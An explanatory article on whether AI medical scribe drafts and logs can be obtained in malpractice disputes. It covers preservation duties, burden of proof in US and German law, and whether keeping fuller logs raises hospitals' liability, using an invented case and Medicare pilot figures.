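There is no well-known malpractice case in which a court has ruled on access to an AI scribe's drafts, prompts or logs. Such a ruling could exist without attracting attention, since many claims settle and courts often do not publish decisions on disclosure. The nearest examples come from other kinds of dispute.

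In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a US court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve chatbot outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations. These orders show that a court can treat AI logs as ordinary evidence, but a malpractice case would involve identifiable health information and a much smaller request.

A public records lawsuit has also produced documents about a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that, according to these documents, the government sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors. The documents are supervisory records, not the prompts or logs behind a doctor's decision.

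#### When the logs are gone

Under the US federal rules, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence, such as logs, once it expects, or should expect, a lawsuit. If it fails to and the evidence can't be replaced, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The court can tell a jury to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it.

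In the invented case, a practice with a 30-day retention limit would have deleted the March recording in April. Nobody expected a lawsuit then, so a court would probably impose no penalty. But if the hospital kept its AI logs for 90 days and the family complained in October, the hospital would have to suspend the deletion of the September summary's logs, due in December. It would also have to tell the vendor, whose own deletion schedule might be shorter.

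Without the logs, the patient usually still bears the burden of proof. She can rely on the signed notes, the order, witnesses and expert opinion. That evidence may be enough for a claim against the emergency doctor, but a claim against the vendor could fail because nobody can show whether the scribe or the March doctor introduced the diagnosis.

Under German law, if a doctor did not record an essential, medically required measure, or did not keep the patient's record for the required period, the court presumes that the doctor did not take the measure, and the burden shifts to the doctor to prove otherwise. It is open to argument whether checking an AI-written diagnosis counts as such a measure, but a doctor who confirmed one before starting a risky drug would have good reason to record the check.

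### Whether fuller logs increase liability

Hospitals and doctors have reason to worry about detailed logs. A claimant's lawyer could use them to show that a doctor signed a long note after eight seconds, dismissed a warning or left an error that was obvious from the transcript. Without the logs, the claimant might be unable to prove any of this. A hospital that keeps more than the law requires could therefore lose cases that a hospital that deleted its logs sooner would win.

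Logs can also make careful doctors look careless. If a doctor checks a note against memory, the log shows only that they signed it after a short interval.

A doctor who did check is also worse off without a record. Suppose the emergency doctor had asked the patient about the diagnosis and she had confirmed it. A year later she might not remember the conversation, and the doctor's account would sound self-serving. A brief entry made at the time, such as "patient confirms AF, diagnosed by GP", would be far more persuasive. Logs could also protect a doctor by showing that the summary tool had received the normal ECG and left it out, which would shift attention to the vendor.

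Lack of information about a tool can also increase liability. HealthDay reports that the American College of Physicians opposed removing the federal transparency rules partly because a "lack of clarity" could raise doctors' liability expenses.

The Medicare pilot recorded both the AI's answer and the final decision, so the difference between them can be calculated. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. If the clinicians did not reverse any of the AI's approvals, they approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). These are decisions about payment, so they don't show how often doctors correct a chart summary.

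The liability argument against keeping records applies most to storing every click indefinitely and least to recording checks on important decisions. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to record which alerts clinicians override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. The record for a high-risk order should also name the source the doctor consulted.
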